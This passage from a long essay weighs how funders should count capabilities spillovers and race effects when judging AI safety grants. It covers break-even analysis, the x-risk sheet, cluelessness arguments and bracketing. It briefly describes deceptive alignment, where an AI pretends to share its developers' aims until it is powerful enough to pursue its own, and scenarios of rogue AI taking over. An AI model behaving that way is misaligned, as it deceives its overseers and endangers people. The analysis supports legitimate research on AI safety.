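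The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a principle of this kind in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that if Abrams refuses and the terrorists carry out the threat, they are responsible for the deaths and he is not, because their action comes between his refusal and the harm. The principle applies only if the person who intervenes knows the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly.

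AI companies do not intend a catastrophe, so the principle would cover the researcher only if the company was reckless, not if it took reasonable care and was unlucky. The cases also differ because Abrams refuses to do something terrible, while the researcher supplies something that the company then uses. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a customer who has just announced a plan to burn down a house is not excused because the customer acted freely. The researcher's position is better than the shopkeeper's, since the purpose is good and the catastrophe is far from certain, but the commercial use of a published method is easy to foresee. This suggests that an evaluator may at most discount the spillover. In the worst case for the example grant, the spillover adds 0.08 points of risk while the direct effect removes 0.02, so the evaluator would have to count the spillover at less than a quarter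 of its full weight for the grant to pass.

Consequentialists reply that other people's decisions are part of what happens after a grant, and that an evaluator should predict them like anything else. A catastrophe harms its victims just as much if a company's decision came between the grant and the disaster. Consequentialists can agree that the company's choices matter in one way, since it might have developed the method without the grant. But a counterfactual estimate of acceleration already accounts for that, and discounting further because the company chose freely risks counting the same fact twice.

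The direct effect depends on other people's choices too. An alignment method prevents nothing until a company adopts it, and FAR.AI's findings changed Gemini only because Google acted on them. An evaluator who gives full credit for benefits that depend on a company's decisions, but discounts harms that depend on the same decisions, needs a reason to treat them differently. Common-sense morality doesn't obviously supply one, since it usually treats causing harm as more serious than failing to provide an equal benefit. The argument from responsibility may help settle how much blame a researcher deserves if things go badly, but it doesn't help a funder work out which grants lower the risk.

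## The view that spillovers and race effects must be counted

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two grants. The first directly lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points but adds 0.015 points by speeding up AI. The second lowers it by 0.01 points and has no side effects. The first grant looks twice as good on direct effects alone, but overall it lowers the risk by only 0.005 points, half as much as the second. People who favour full accounting think cases like this show that spillovers and race effects must, in principle, be counted, because a funder who wants to reduce the risk has no reason to care whether a change in it comes from a better alignment method or an earlier product launch.

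Leaving side effects out in practice treats them as zero, and hardly anyone would defend that estimate for every project. Some safety projects accelerate AI trivially and bring a large benefit, while others accelerate it a lot for little benefit. A funder who has decided not to consider side effects cannot tell them apart. Applicants also respond to what funders count. If two versions of an experiment would teach researchers equally much, but one also produces a recipe for a better chatbot, the team has little reason to choose the other unless someone counts the side effects.

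### Raising safety relative to capabilities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned this idea into a standard for individual research papers. They observe that a model can do better on a safety test because it has become safer in particular or because it has become more capable in general. One of their examples is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it saw in training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report progress on safety after only training a better classifier. If that trend held, a perfectly accurate classifier would still score only about 88 on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100. Some methods beat the trend without raising accuracy much, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to look for these.

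They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes a proxy for general capability, such as image classification accuracy or Atari scores. Safety should improve relative to capabilities, and more cautious researchers should try to leave capabilities unchanged. The second measurement matters because, as *Safetywashing* (2024) later found, around half of AI safety benchmarks closely track general capabilities.

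A researcher can meet the stricter standard without knowing whether acceleration is harmful, which is part of its appeal. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the effect of greater capabilities on safety mixed, but if a project causes no acceleration, a·h is zero whatever the value of h. Researchers can sometimes get closer to zero acceleration by narrowing their goal. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working on the other two.

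The looser standard, a better ratio of safety to capabilities, is harder to interpret. If a method adds ten points to a robustness score and one point to an accuracy score, the ratio of ten to one isn't meaningful because the two scales are unrelated. A funder would have to convert the capability gain into weeks of AI progress. Suppose the best models improve by 13 points a year on some general index, or a quarter of a point a week, and a safety method adds half a point. If every company adopts it, the method brings AI forward by at most about two weeks, and by less if another team would soon have found it. Even this calculation omits the extra revenue from a model that produces fewer embarrassing outputs but scores no higher on the index.

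Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build the models, since capabilities research is obviously not neglected. This is good advice about where to spend effort, but the lack of neglect also weakens their case a little, because a safety researcher who advances capabilities in a crowded field probably makes less difference by doing so.

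### The questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote an "x-risk sheet" (x-risk is short for existential risk), a questionnaire for authors to complete and attach to their papers. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work would reduce risk, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for further remarks. Authors have to name one way their work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. They also tick a box if it would help with any of a long list of general goals, including planning, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". The team in the example grant, which wants models to follow instructions more faithfully, would have to tick that box.

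Another question is whether the approach trades off strongly against capability or economic usefulness. If it does, that counts against the work, because companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt it unless regulation forces them to. A method can therefore look bad for making a model either more or less useful. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, has the second problem. In their sample answers, Hendrycks and Mazeika say it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises training costs considerably. They still judge that it improves the balance, but note that other work on adversarial training has improved language models' overall performance.

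One completed sheet includes a race effect. Its authors developed ways to read and steer a language model's internal representations, and they argue that this would not broadly improve capabilities, because the underlying model stays fixed. But they concede that people might become less concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. Companies or countries might then race harder. Elsewhere on the sheet, the authors say their work makes progress on deceptive alignment, which they describe as historically the most intractable failure of this kind. The race effect would therefore grow as the research appeared more successful. They don't estimate its size, so a reader can't tell how much of the benefit it would cancel.

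The sheet for *HarmBench* (2024), a set of tests for automated attacks on language models, acknowledges a commercial spillover, since tools for finding failures could make AI more reliable and so give companies stronger economic reasons to deploy it in more autonomous roles. *HarmBench* claims that its contribution to preventing malicious use currently outweighs this, again without giving numbers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which studies how to remove dangerous knowledge from models, had an easier case to make because its method takes capabilities away.

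The questionnaire doesn't seem to have become common in the field, though its early prospects were decent. The organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 in awards for papers that adequately explained their bearing on existential risk, according to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022). *HarmBench* and *The WMDP Benchmark* included the questionnaire in February and March 2024. Later examples are hard to find, but an appendix is easy to overlook. Hendrycks is also a co-author of both papers, so they are weak evidence that anyone else took up the practice.

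### Counting without a full estimate

A funder can take side effects into account without estimating each one precisely. Break-even analysis starts from the decision and works backwards to find how large the side effects would have to be to change it. With no race effect, the acceleration at which a grant stops reducing risk is:

break-even acceleration = d / h

For the example grant, the threshold is again one week if h is 0.02 points per week and four weeks if h is 0.005. If the grant also has a race effect that adds 0.01 points, the funder first subtracts that amount from d, which lowers the thresholds to half a week and two weeks.

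The reviewer then only has to judge whether the project could plausibly bring AI forward by more than that, which is much easier than estimating the amount. In the earlier illustration based on workforce size, all 600 technical safety researchers together brought AI forward by about a quarter of a week per year, so an ordinary project would fall far below even the one-week threshold. A training method that every company might adopt could exceed it, so it deserves closer review.

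The table is a sensitivity analysis of the example grant, showing which uncertainties matter most. It varies one quantity at a time over its earlier range and holds the others at d = 0.02 points, a = 2 weeks and h = 0.009 points per week. Negative numbers mean that the grant lowers risk.

| Quantity varied | Net change at low end | Net change at high end | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration, 0 to 4 weeks | −0.020 | +0.016 | 0.036 |
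| Risk per week, −0.002 to +0.02 points | −0.024 | +0.020 | 0.044 |
| Direct effect, 0.005 to 0.05 points | +0.013 | −0.032 | 0.045 |

With these invented but not unreasonable ranges, uncertainty about the direct effect matters as much as uncertainty about either part of the spillover. Anyone who leaves out the spillover because it is too uncertain would need to explain why they still count the direct effect.

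The table can also guide further research. Risk per week is the same for every grant, so a funder can settle on a range once and reuse it. This limits motivated reasoning, because a reviewer can't assume that acceleration is deadly when judging one applicant and harmless when judging another. Acceleration differs between grants, but a few conversations with engineers might narrow the estimate. If they showed that the example grant could bring AI forward by half a week at most, the worst case would be −0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.01 points, and the funder could approve it without learning more about h.

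Some comparisons need no numerical estimates. If two projects have similar race effects, and one has a larger direct effect and causes less acceleration, that one is better at every positive value of h.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, has taken a simpler approach. Its model for comparing causes lets users enter a probability that a project meant to reduce existential risk will backfire. If a project has a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected benefit is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of what it would be with no such risk. This method is quick, but a funder can't tell from a single probability what to change about the project.

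### What funders publish about side effects

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has the strongest reason to do this kind of analysis. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Thorstad and Mogensen defend simple rules for small donors but recommend detailed models for donors of this size.

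Open Philanthropy's public criteria are mostly about direct effects. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a roughly $40 million call for technical safety research, explains which dangers the funder worries about and which of 21 research areas it prefers. It sets no test for capabilities spillover, though staff may well discuss acceleration privately. For policy work, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists "project risks" among the evaluation criteria, a category broad enough to include race effects.

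Some of the technical criteria probably screen out spillovers by accident. In Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a companion guide to the research areas, the section on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules) excludes work on cases where a model merely hallucinates or makes a mistake. The funder expects developers to fix those failures anyway as they make models more capable. Fixing them sooner would also improve the product, so the rule avoids some acceleration, though its stated purpose is to avoid redundant work. The same section suggests that new tests should ideally measure any loss of general capabilities. Researchers who do this also have the data to report a gain, which is half of what Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for.

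The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had reason to think about acceleration, and one of them, Oliver Habryka, has publicly argued that some alignment work sped AI up considerably. But *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by the fund's outgoing lead, discusses different side effects, namely legal and reputational risks to the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Unusual grants created a disproportionate share of this risk, and over time the risk affected which grants the lead was willing to consider. A funder can evidently let hard-to-quantify harms influence its decisions when they would fall on its own organisation.

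The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process, which has distributed over $100 million in grants, including another programme's. According to the same announcement, evaluators rank projects, each funder chooses which evaluators to defer to and by how much, and funders who want to support the same project split the cost. Any counting of side effects is left to the evaluators' judgment. The announcement describes no way for a funder who considers a project harmful to stop the others from funding it. If five funders each had an independent 20% chance of overlooking a serious spillover, the probability that at least one would overlook it and fund the project would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real funders share evaluators and talk to one another, so their mistakes are not independent, but one funder's mistake can still be enough to get a harmful project funded.

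### Withholding results

A researcher who expects a large spillover may be able to avoid it by sharing the results with fewer people. In the earlier case, the example grant's spillover adds 0.03 points and outweighs its direct effect. If sharing the method only with other safety researchers kept half of the direct effect and removed nine tenths of the spillover, the total would be −0.01 + 0.003 = −0.007 points, and the grant would be worth making.

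In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, announced that it would not publish most results from its new research programme unless it had a specific reason to. It feared that its findings might contribute to capabilities, and it wanted its researchers to think without worrying about what they could safely publish. At the end of 2020 it reported that the programme had largely failed, and by 2024 it had made policy and public communication its main priorities. Outsiders haven't seen the work, so they can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the failure or kept anything dangerous from spreading.

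Secrecy is easiest to justify for an idea that developers are bound to discover on the way to more powerful AI. The researcher can wait until somebody else publishes it and then discuss its implications for safety freely, losing only the discussion in the meantime. Secrecy makes less sense for a method that prevents a catastrophe only if companies adopt it. Withholding part of a research programme can leave other researchers without the piece they need, and people who share their work freely generally make faster progress. Some researchers who decide case by case find doing so stressful and never learn whether they chose correctly, but still prefer it to a blanket policy.

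### Discouraged researchers and arbitrary numbers

Critics worry that counting side effects will mostly deter conscientious people. Someone who feels responsible for any harm they cause may take a vague route to acceleration seriously while dismissing an equally vague route to safety. Taken far enough, this reasoning would rule out even talking about existential risk, since that draws attention and investment to AI. Less scrupulous researchers can treat a questionnaire like a university ethics form and write whatever gets them through. Defenders of the x-risk sheet accept that people will game it, but argue that vague claims made in conversation with funders are easier to game, because a written answer at least gives critics something definite to challenge.

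Whether screening helps depends on how many good projects it stops along with the harmful ones. Suppose 90 projects each do 1 unit of good and 10 each do 3 units of harm, for a net total of 60 units. A screen that stops eight of the harmful projects and a fifth of the good ones raises the total to 72 − 6 = 66. If it stops two fifths of the good ones, the total falls to 54 − 6 = 48. Nobody has measured these error rates for AI safety grants, so the critics could be right about a strict screen. Break-even analysis should do less damage than a general warning about acceleration, because it lets through any project that is clearly below the threshold.

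Another objection to counting is that the numbers are arbitrary. Nobody has data on how much risk a week of acceleration adds, and the example grant's net effect of −0.002 points, calculated from midpoints, looks far more exact than it is. Reporting a range or a threshold mostly fixes the false precision, but the arbitrariness is harder to remove. Advocates of counting reply that decisions imply numbers anyway. A funder who expects two weeks of acceleration from the example grant and still approves it is acting as if each week adds less than 0.01 points. But a funder who follows bracketing can act this way without believing it, and would deny having any such estimate.

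The statistical argument for ignoring noisy estimates is also weaker than it first appears. In the earlier illustration, charging every project the average side effect of 5 units gave the smallest mean squared error, 9. The reviewers can do slightly better still by moving from that average towards their own estimate, in proportion to how reliable it is. With a standard deviation of 3 between projects and a standard error of 10 in the estimates, the formula gives:

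weight on the estimate = 3² / (3² + 10²) ≈ 0.08

A reviewer who estimates 25 units of harm would then enter about 6.7, and the mean squared error would fall to about 8.3. If the standard error were 4, the weight would rise to 0.36 and the mean squared error would fall to about 5.8. A noisy estimate should therefore get a small weight, but the weight should be zero only if the estimate contains no information. To use this method, the funder must know roughly how large side effects are on average and how much they vary between projects. Nobody has yet collected the data needed to work this out for AI safety grants.

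## The view that the overall sign cannot be known

A funder can only move a noisy estimate towards the average if they know roughly what the average is. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on how little anyone can foresee of their actions' long-term effects, thinks nobody can give an average for AI safety without making it up. In *Quotes*, where he collects recent remarks on how safety work can backfire, he doubts that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to call a project positive or negative in expectation. He has the same doubt about the direct effect, so he disagrees both with evaluators who leave out side effects and with those who try to count them.

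This view differs from the belief that safety work does harm, which takes the sign as known and implies that the work should stop. DiGiovanni thinks that nobody can assess the consequences of stopping it either. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he points out that blocking another person's project can be as hard to evaluate as the project itself, because on some reasonable estimates the project would have done a great deal of good.

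### The premises

DiGiovanni addresses people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, an aim he calls impartial altruism. Their problem, in his view, is unawareness: many possible consequences of an action have never occurred to them, and they can picture others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers a future in which the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of it. DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of the argument has three premises:

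1. To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect A's total consequences to be better. More exactly, they must expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up every possible consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect this idealised self to rate A higher than B, lower, or the same. A precise expected value would be arbitrary, and so would a rougher best guess.
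3. Everyone's understanding is in fact this coarse, for every pair of actions.

It follows that impartial altruism doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. A safety funder could accept the first two premises and keep funding the same work, so the argument depends mostly on the third.

DiGiovanni supports this view partly by arguing that the considerations people know about are a biased sample. People who like to act tend to think of reasons why acting helps, and risk-averse people tend to think of dangers. Which considerations people know about also depends on what their friends happen to discuss. Nobody knows how these biases balance out, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from the known effects of a grant to the unknown ones.

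A common reply is that unforeseen effects cancel out, as they do in Greaves's example of the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one such effect is evidence about the rest. A funder who learns that a safety method could make companies complacent might conclude that there are more harms still unnoticed, or that the main one has now been found. Robi Rahman, commenting on the summary, objected that evidence about the direction of an error is good news, because the funder can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and leaves the overall correction ambiguous. This is plausible, but an ambiguous correction, like a spillover of unknown sign, matters only if it could be large compared with the direct effect.

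### What people who do the work say

DiGiovanni cites people who work on AI safety despite worrying that it could backfire, including Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In an interview published in October 2025, Karnofsky gave alignment research as an example of a project that "seems really nice" but might do tremendous harm. It could draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or persuade them that the problem is closer to solved than it is.

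He thought policy work was just as risky. He argued that giving a government more options isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office to use them. Most policies also centralise or decentralise power, and either could be a mistake. He called AI "too multidimensional", with too many considerations pointing in opposite directions. He also had much more mundane worries, such as a researcher who does excellent work but annoys the one person whose cooperation matters.

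Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described a narrower conflict in November 2025. Having only a few AI developers may reduce the risk of catastrophe, because two companies can coordinate more easily than ten and a regulator can watch them more closely. But if they succeed, a very small group would control an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks there is little reason, based on history, to expect that to go well for everyone else.

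Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast on which both spoke, added that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. As an invented example, suppose a policy favouring a few developers cuts this risk by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the risk that a small group seizes lasting power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. In exchange for that added point, the policy removes 5 points of risk if the chance of losing control is 50%, but only 0.01 points if it is 0.1%. The policy does more good than harm only if the chance is above 10%, a threshold well within the range Wiblin gave.

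Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly supported ways to produce more knowledge and talent. The writer Wei Dai argues that solving safety problems that company leaders already recognise may lead companies to deploy AI sooner.

This testimony is good evidence that the risks are numerous and that experienced people take them seriously, but weaker evidence that nobody can weigh them. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the page for the same interview, lists several things he thinks a frontier AI company can usefully do, including developing cheap safety measures that competitors might copy and gathering data on what advanced AI can do. He evidently thinks he can tell some good projects from bad ones. DiGiovanni would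 have to say that Karnofsky is right about the difficulties but unjustified in his remaining confidence.

### How much alignment research is ambiguous

Michael St. Jules has defended a more moderate, case-by-case view. In his discussion of technical alignment research, he treats a project's sign as ambiguous if a reasonable person could disagree that it does good overall, unless someone has worked through the trade-offs in detail. He was particularly concerned that work that makes extinction less likely could make some futures with enormous suffering more likely.

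A safety researcher who disagreed with St. Jules gave the example of studying what happens if a programmer's sign error, or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a computer, makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal. To the researcher, it seemed clearly better for someone to think about this than for nobody to. St. Jules replied that even private research isn't necessarily good in expectation, and that publishing it could shift other people's attention in unhelpful directions. The researcher compared this to a firefighter who won't spray a burning wall because anything might happen when the wall gets wet. On the researcher's view, only a comparably clear and specific harm should outweigh a clear and specific benefit.

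St. Jules and an opponent largely agreed that some publications help on some reasonable views and do no harm on any, while others help on some views and harm on others. They disagreed about how much research belongs in each group. The example grant belongs in the second group because its method, unlike an analysis of sign errors, has an obvious commercial use. If the opponent is right about the proportions, most technical work avoids the problem. Governance work may avoid it less often, as the opponent conceded.

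### A numerical example

DiGiovanni illustrates his own, stronger claim with AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. He divides the future into four possibilities: rogue AI takes over, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens. To calculate the value of working on control, one would multiply the change it makes in each possibility's probability by that possibility's value, then add the results.

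In his first case, the work lowers the probability of a rogue-AI future by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.9 to "something else" and 0.1 to malevolent humans. With values of 0.7 for rogue AI, 2 for benevolent humans, −0.2 for malevolent humans and 0 for the rest, the total is:

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs:

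| What differs between the two cases | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a future run by benevolent humans | 2.0; total +0.0058 | 0.2; total −0.0122 |
| Change in the probability of rogue AI | −0.5 points; total +0.0005 | +0.5 points; total −0.0045 |
| Where the probability taken from rogue AI goes | All to benevolent humans; total +0.0010 | Four fifths to "something else"; total −0.0003 |

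The changes in probability are far larger than one person's work could cause, but dividing them all by 1,000 wouldn't change any of their signs. A funder therefore faces the same problem even if the grant is small.

DiGiovanni says that he made the numbers up and that this is part of his point, since nobody has a reason to prefer narrower ranges. But the example shows only that ranges this wide leave the overall sign undetermined. The dispute is over whether a careful person must hold ranges this wide, and DiGiovanni puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to narrow them.

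The first pair also depends on an unusually broad goal. The work prevents a rogue-AI future in both cases, and does harm in the second only because humans would run the universe worse than the AI would. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that would kill people now alive wouldn't count the second case as a failure. The other two pairs still matter to this funder, because control research might make companies complacent or increase the chance of a war with new weapons. The narrower goal therefore removes some of the uncertainty, but leaves the acceleration and race effects that made the example grant hard to judge.

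### Whether a rational person needs a best guess

Many critics reject the second premise. They argue that people have to choose something, so they may as well choose what seems best. DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose but denies that this gives them an impartial reason for one option over the other, since they can choose for some other reason or for none.

A better version of the reply is based on forecasting. Skilled forecasters beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions, even when they guess quickly and don't trace every possible cause. Gregory Lewis, as quoted in DiGiovanni's summary, argues that comparing the effects of actions is a similar challenge, so their record justifies trusting our guesses about which actions tend to be better. A guess that is right 51% of the time is worth following if there is nothing else to go on.

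DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that such guesses beat chance when they concern the total effect on everyone who will ever live. An intuition that a grant is good might reflect the truth or the arguments the reviewer happened to hear. Unless there is reason to think the truth had more influence, he says, the intuition is one more piece of evidence to weigh and cannot settle whether the grant does more good than harm.

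His answer is convincing for total welfare, but less so for some of the quantities a funder needs. A forecaster can estimate the chance that another laboratory will publish a similar alignment method within three months, and the funder can later check the forecast. Enough such forecasts would show whether reviewers can estimate acceleration. They would provide almost no evidence about how much risk each week of acceleration adds, but a funder using break-even analysis might need only a rough range for that. DiGiovanni could still object that the project has effects no one has listed.

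Accepting the best-guess reply also creates a problem for evaluators who want to leave side effects out. As DiGiovanni notes, someone who thinks we should form best guesses about all the consequences should include as many considerations as possible, even strange ones. An evaluator who defends a guess about the direct effect on these grounds must also make one about acceleration.

### Whether better theory would help

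Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objects that ordinary decisions have the same features. People choose careers and countries without precise models, and consequences they never thought of often matter, yet we don't usually say they have no reason for their choices. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. Someone eating a sandwich knows enough about sandwiches to dismiss the possibility that some unknown mechanism will make this one fatal. He thinks understanding becomes too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

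Ngo also asked whether we would still be clueless about founding an AI safety movement if we had a theory of society and politics as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni said we would, because such a project is too unlike the cases anyone could have tested the theory on. In a July 2026 question-and-answer session, Ben West asked about a more relevant theory, one about movements that try to shape transformative technologies. DiGiovanni suspected that it wouldn't be enough either, but found it hard to say without knowing what the theory would look like. He thinks that enough evidence and modelling could in principle end cluelessness about some choices, but that the bar is very high.

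That makes cluelessness a gap in current knowledge that people might reduce. Ngo believes the safety movement has already learned useful lessons from its mistakes, and that better decision-making habits could have prevented many of those mistakes. DiGiovanni asks why those lessons should outweigh the damage already done, or the further mistakes that people will make because they still know too little.

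West also questioned DiGiovanni's historical cases, in which a new consideration made an apparently good project look bad. These include early warnings about advanced AI, which may have encouraged people to build it. West replied that people knew about this danger at the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" by 2011, and West remembered someone making the same complaint about MIRI in 2015. If people knew of the risk and underestimated it, the remedy is better estimation. DiGiovanni answered that they knew about it only in outline, and gave it too little weight because they couldn't see how specifically it would do harm. But almost any misjudged risk fits that description, so these cases do little to distinguish unawareness from ordinary error.

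### Whether the argument covers everything

If the third premise is true, it applies to far more than AI safety. A donor couldn't say that malaria nets do more good overall than burning the money, or that alignment research does more good than making AI as powerful as possible. Some philosophers take this as proof that one of the premises is false. They argue that we are less certain of any premise about idealised selves than we are that some actions are better than others.

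DiGiovanni accepts nearly all of the conclusion. He thinks people are probably clueless at present about which of any two actions is better from an impartial point of view. In his view, nobody can simply see that one action has better total consequences, because that intuition is only as good as the weighing of consequences it depends on. He adds that burning the money or harming people can still be wrong for other reasons.

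*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, objects that the boundary between a trustworthy best guess and an untrustworthy one is unclear, and that people can justifiably compare two actions in at least some contrived situations. The contrived situations wouldn't help a funder much, but the unclear boundary might, because best guesses about a narrow goal, such as preventing an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years, could be trustworthy. DiGiovanni doubts this because he expects the arrival of superintelligent AI to be so unfamiliar that intuition fails even over a few years.

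Another entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, rejects the first premise and recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. DiGiovanni replies that some reason to fund a project isn't enough, because the reasons in favour have to outweigh those against. This reply is fair if the reviewer knows of serious reasons on both sides, as with the example grant.

The argument applies to much more than AI safety, which limits its use as a criticism of AI safety in particular. A donor who moves money from alignment research to malaria nets because the sign of safety work is unknowable has not applied the same argument to the nets. The move would make sense only with an additional principle, such as bracketing.

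### What it recommends

Funders often look for projects that are better than doing nothing on every reasonable estimate. DiGiovanni shows that finding one may not be enough to decide what to fund. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a small project is worth exactly 1, and a larger one is worth anything from −5 to 10. The small project is better than doing nothing, but the funder can't rank the larger project against either option, so impartial altruism gives no reason to choose the small project over the larger one.

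DiGiovanni doubts that waiting for better information can be justified without arbitrary guesses, though he recommends it to people who think they can do so. Saving money might leave a valuable project unfunded at the only time when it could have worked, and further research might lead the funder to a worse project later.

Someone who accepts the whole argument can still act on other values, such as honesty, compassion and loyalty to particular people. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, Di Giovanni (2025) develops this idea by setting aside the impartial point of view itself, rather than particular consequences, when it gives no guidance. He has no complete theory of what remains. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he suggests that refusing to do something that seems evil needs much less justification than trying to do good.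 A researcher could therefore refuse to mislead a regulator about a model's dangers without estimating the effect on the long-term future. But these values would give little help to a funder choosing between two honest alignment teams.

DiGiovanni also suggests a test for people who don't accept that they are clueless. They could compare how accurate forecasting methods are in fields where new considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions with how accurate they are in more settled fields. If a method stayed accurate as such reversals became more common, it would deserve more trust on questions about advanced AI.

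## Whether bracketing works when both effects bear on the same catastrophe

The published bracketing rule lets a funder set aside locations of value, meaning people or regions of space and time, but not causal pathways such as "faster product development". A funder who wants to support alignment research but thinks nobody can assess acceleration therefore can't use the rule to set the spillover aside and count only the 0.02 percentage points by which the example grant directly lowers the risk.

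### One person, two effects

In the malaria example, the effects the donor can't assess fall on future generations, so dropping them leaves the comparison between the two children intact.

The example grant has no such division, because an AI catastrophe would kill mostly the same people whether a missing alignment method or an early product launch led to it. The direct effect lowers the chance that a particular nurse dies in the catastrophe by 0.02 points. Acceleration changes that chance by anything from −0.008 to +0.08 points, so the overall change is between −0.028 and +0.06 points. The committee can't agree whether the grant is good for her, so under the rule it sets her aside, including the 0.02-point reduction from the direct effect. The same applies to everyone else the catastrophe would kill.

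An evaluator using Kollin and colleagues' formula can't keep only part of the grant's effect on the nurse. The formula multiplies each possible outcome's value to her by its probability given the grant, then adds up the results. The probability that she dies already reflects everything that makes her death more or less likely, so the formula has no separate term for alignment.

DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, has corrected a similar misreading. When a reader welcomed bracketing as a formal version of the advice to focus on first-order consequences, DiGiovanni replied that it doesn't in general recommend this. An option can look better for some group on its first-order effects but be impossible to compare for them once all effects are counted, in which case bracketing leaves that group out. It still includes people for whom an option is clearly better, even if the option affects them only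 through a long chain of events.

The same reader pointed out that AI might soon kill the people sleeping under the malaria nets, so setting aside the far future wouldn't obviously favour nets over AI safety. DiGiovanni answered that a safety funder would still have to show that some concrete project lowers the risk in expectation, which he doubts, and that it helps the remaining beneficiaries more cheaply than alternatives such as the best animal welfare work. The example grant does not meet the first condition.

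Kollin and colleagues are sceptical about the direct effect too. They quote the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable member of the committee would say that work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. The paper calls this unjustified confidence, because efforts to avert catastrophes can backfire. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens might help someone build a weapon. If that is right, a funder who brackets honestly might have to set aside the direct effect even without spillover.

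Applied to individual people, the rule may still approve the grant, but only because it gives someone a job, which is an odd reason to fund work against human extinction. Suppose that survival is worth 10,000 units to each person, so the change in risk is worth between −6 and +2.8 units to each, and that the grant gives one researcher a job worth 10 units to her. She gains between 4 and 12.8 units, whichever committee member is right. Adding anyone else to the set makes the sign of the total indeterminate (with one more person, the total runs from −2 to +15.6), so the only maximal bracket-set contains her alone. The rule therefore recommends the grant, leaving aside what else the money could buy.

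### Dividing the future into periods

When the locations are regions of space and time rather than people, a simple version of the rule divides the future into the next decade and everything after it. The values below are invented, and positive numbers mean the grant does good.

| Period | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next decade | −3 to −1 | +1 to +2 |
| Later | −5 to +9 | −5 to +9 |
| Total | −8 to +8 | −4 to +11 |

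The total is indeterminate in both cases, and so is the later period alone. The next decade is therefore the only maximal bracket-set, so the rule counts against the grant in case 1 and for it in case 2.

Either case could describe a real alignment grant. In case 1, acceleration might move some catastrophes from the 2040s into the 2030s, making the next decade worse even if the total number stayed the same. In case 2, the method might mostly give people more reliable software for a few years. The grant's purpose was to make later, more powerful models safer, but the rule drops that benefit in both cases, so a funder in case 2 would be paying for better software.

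One participant in the online discussion of bracketing expects that a version based on space and time would ignore everything from around the arrival of artificial general intelligence onward, though he is unsure exactly when the cutoff would fall. This seems roughly right, since the committee would start to disagree about nearly everything at that point, which is also when alignment research is supposed to start producing benefits.

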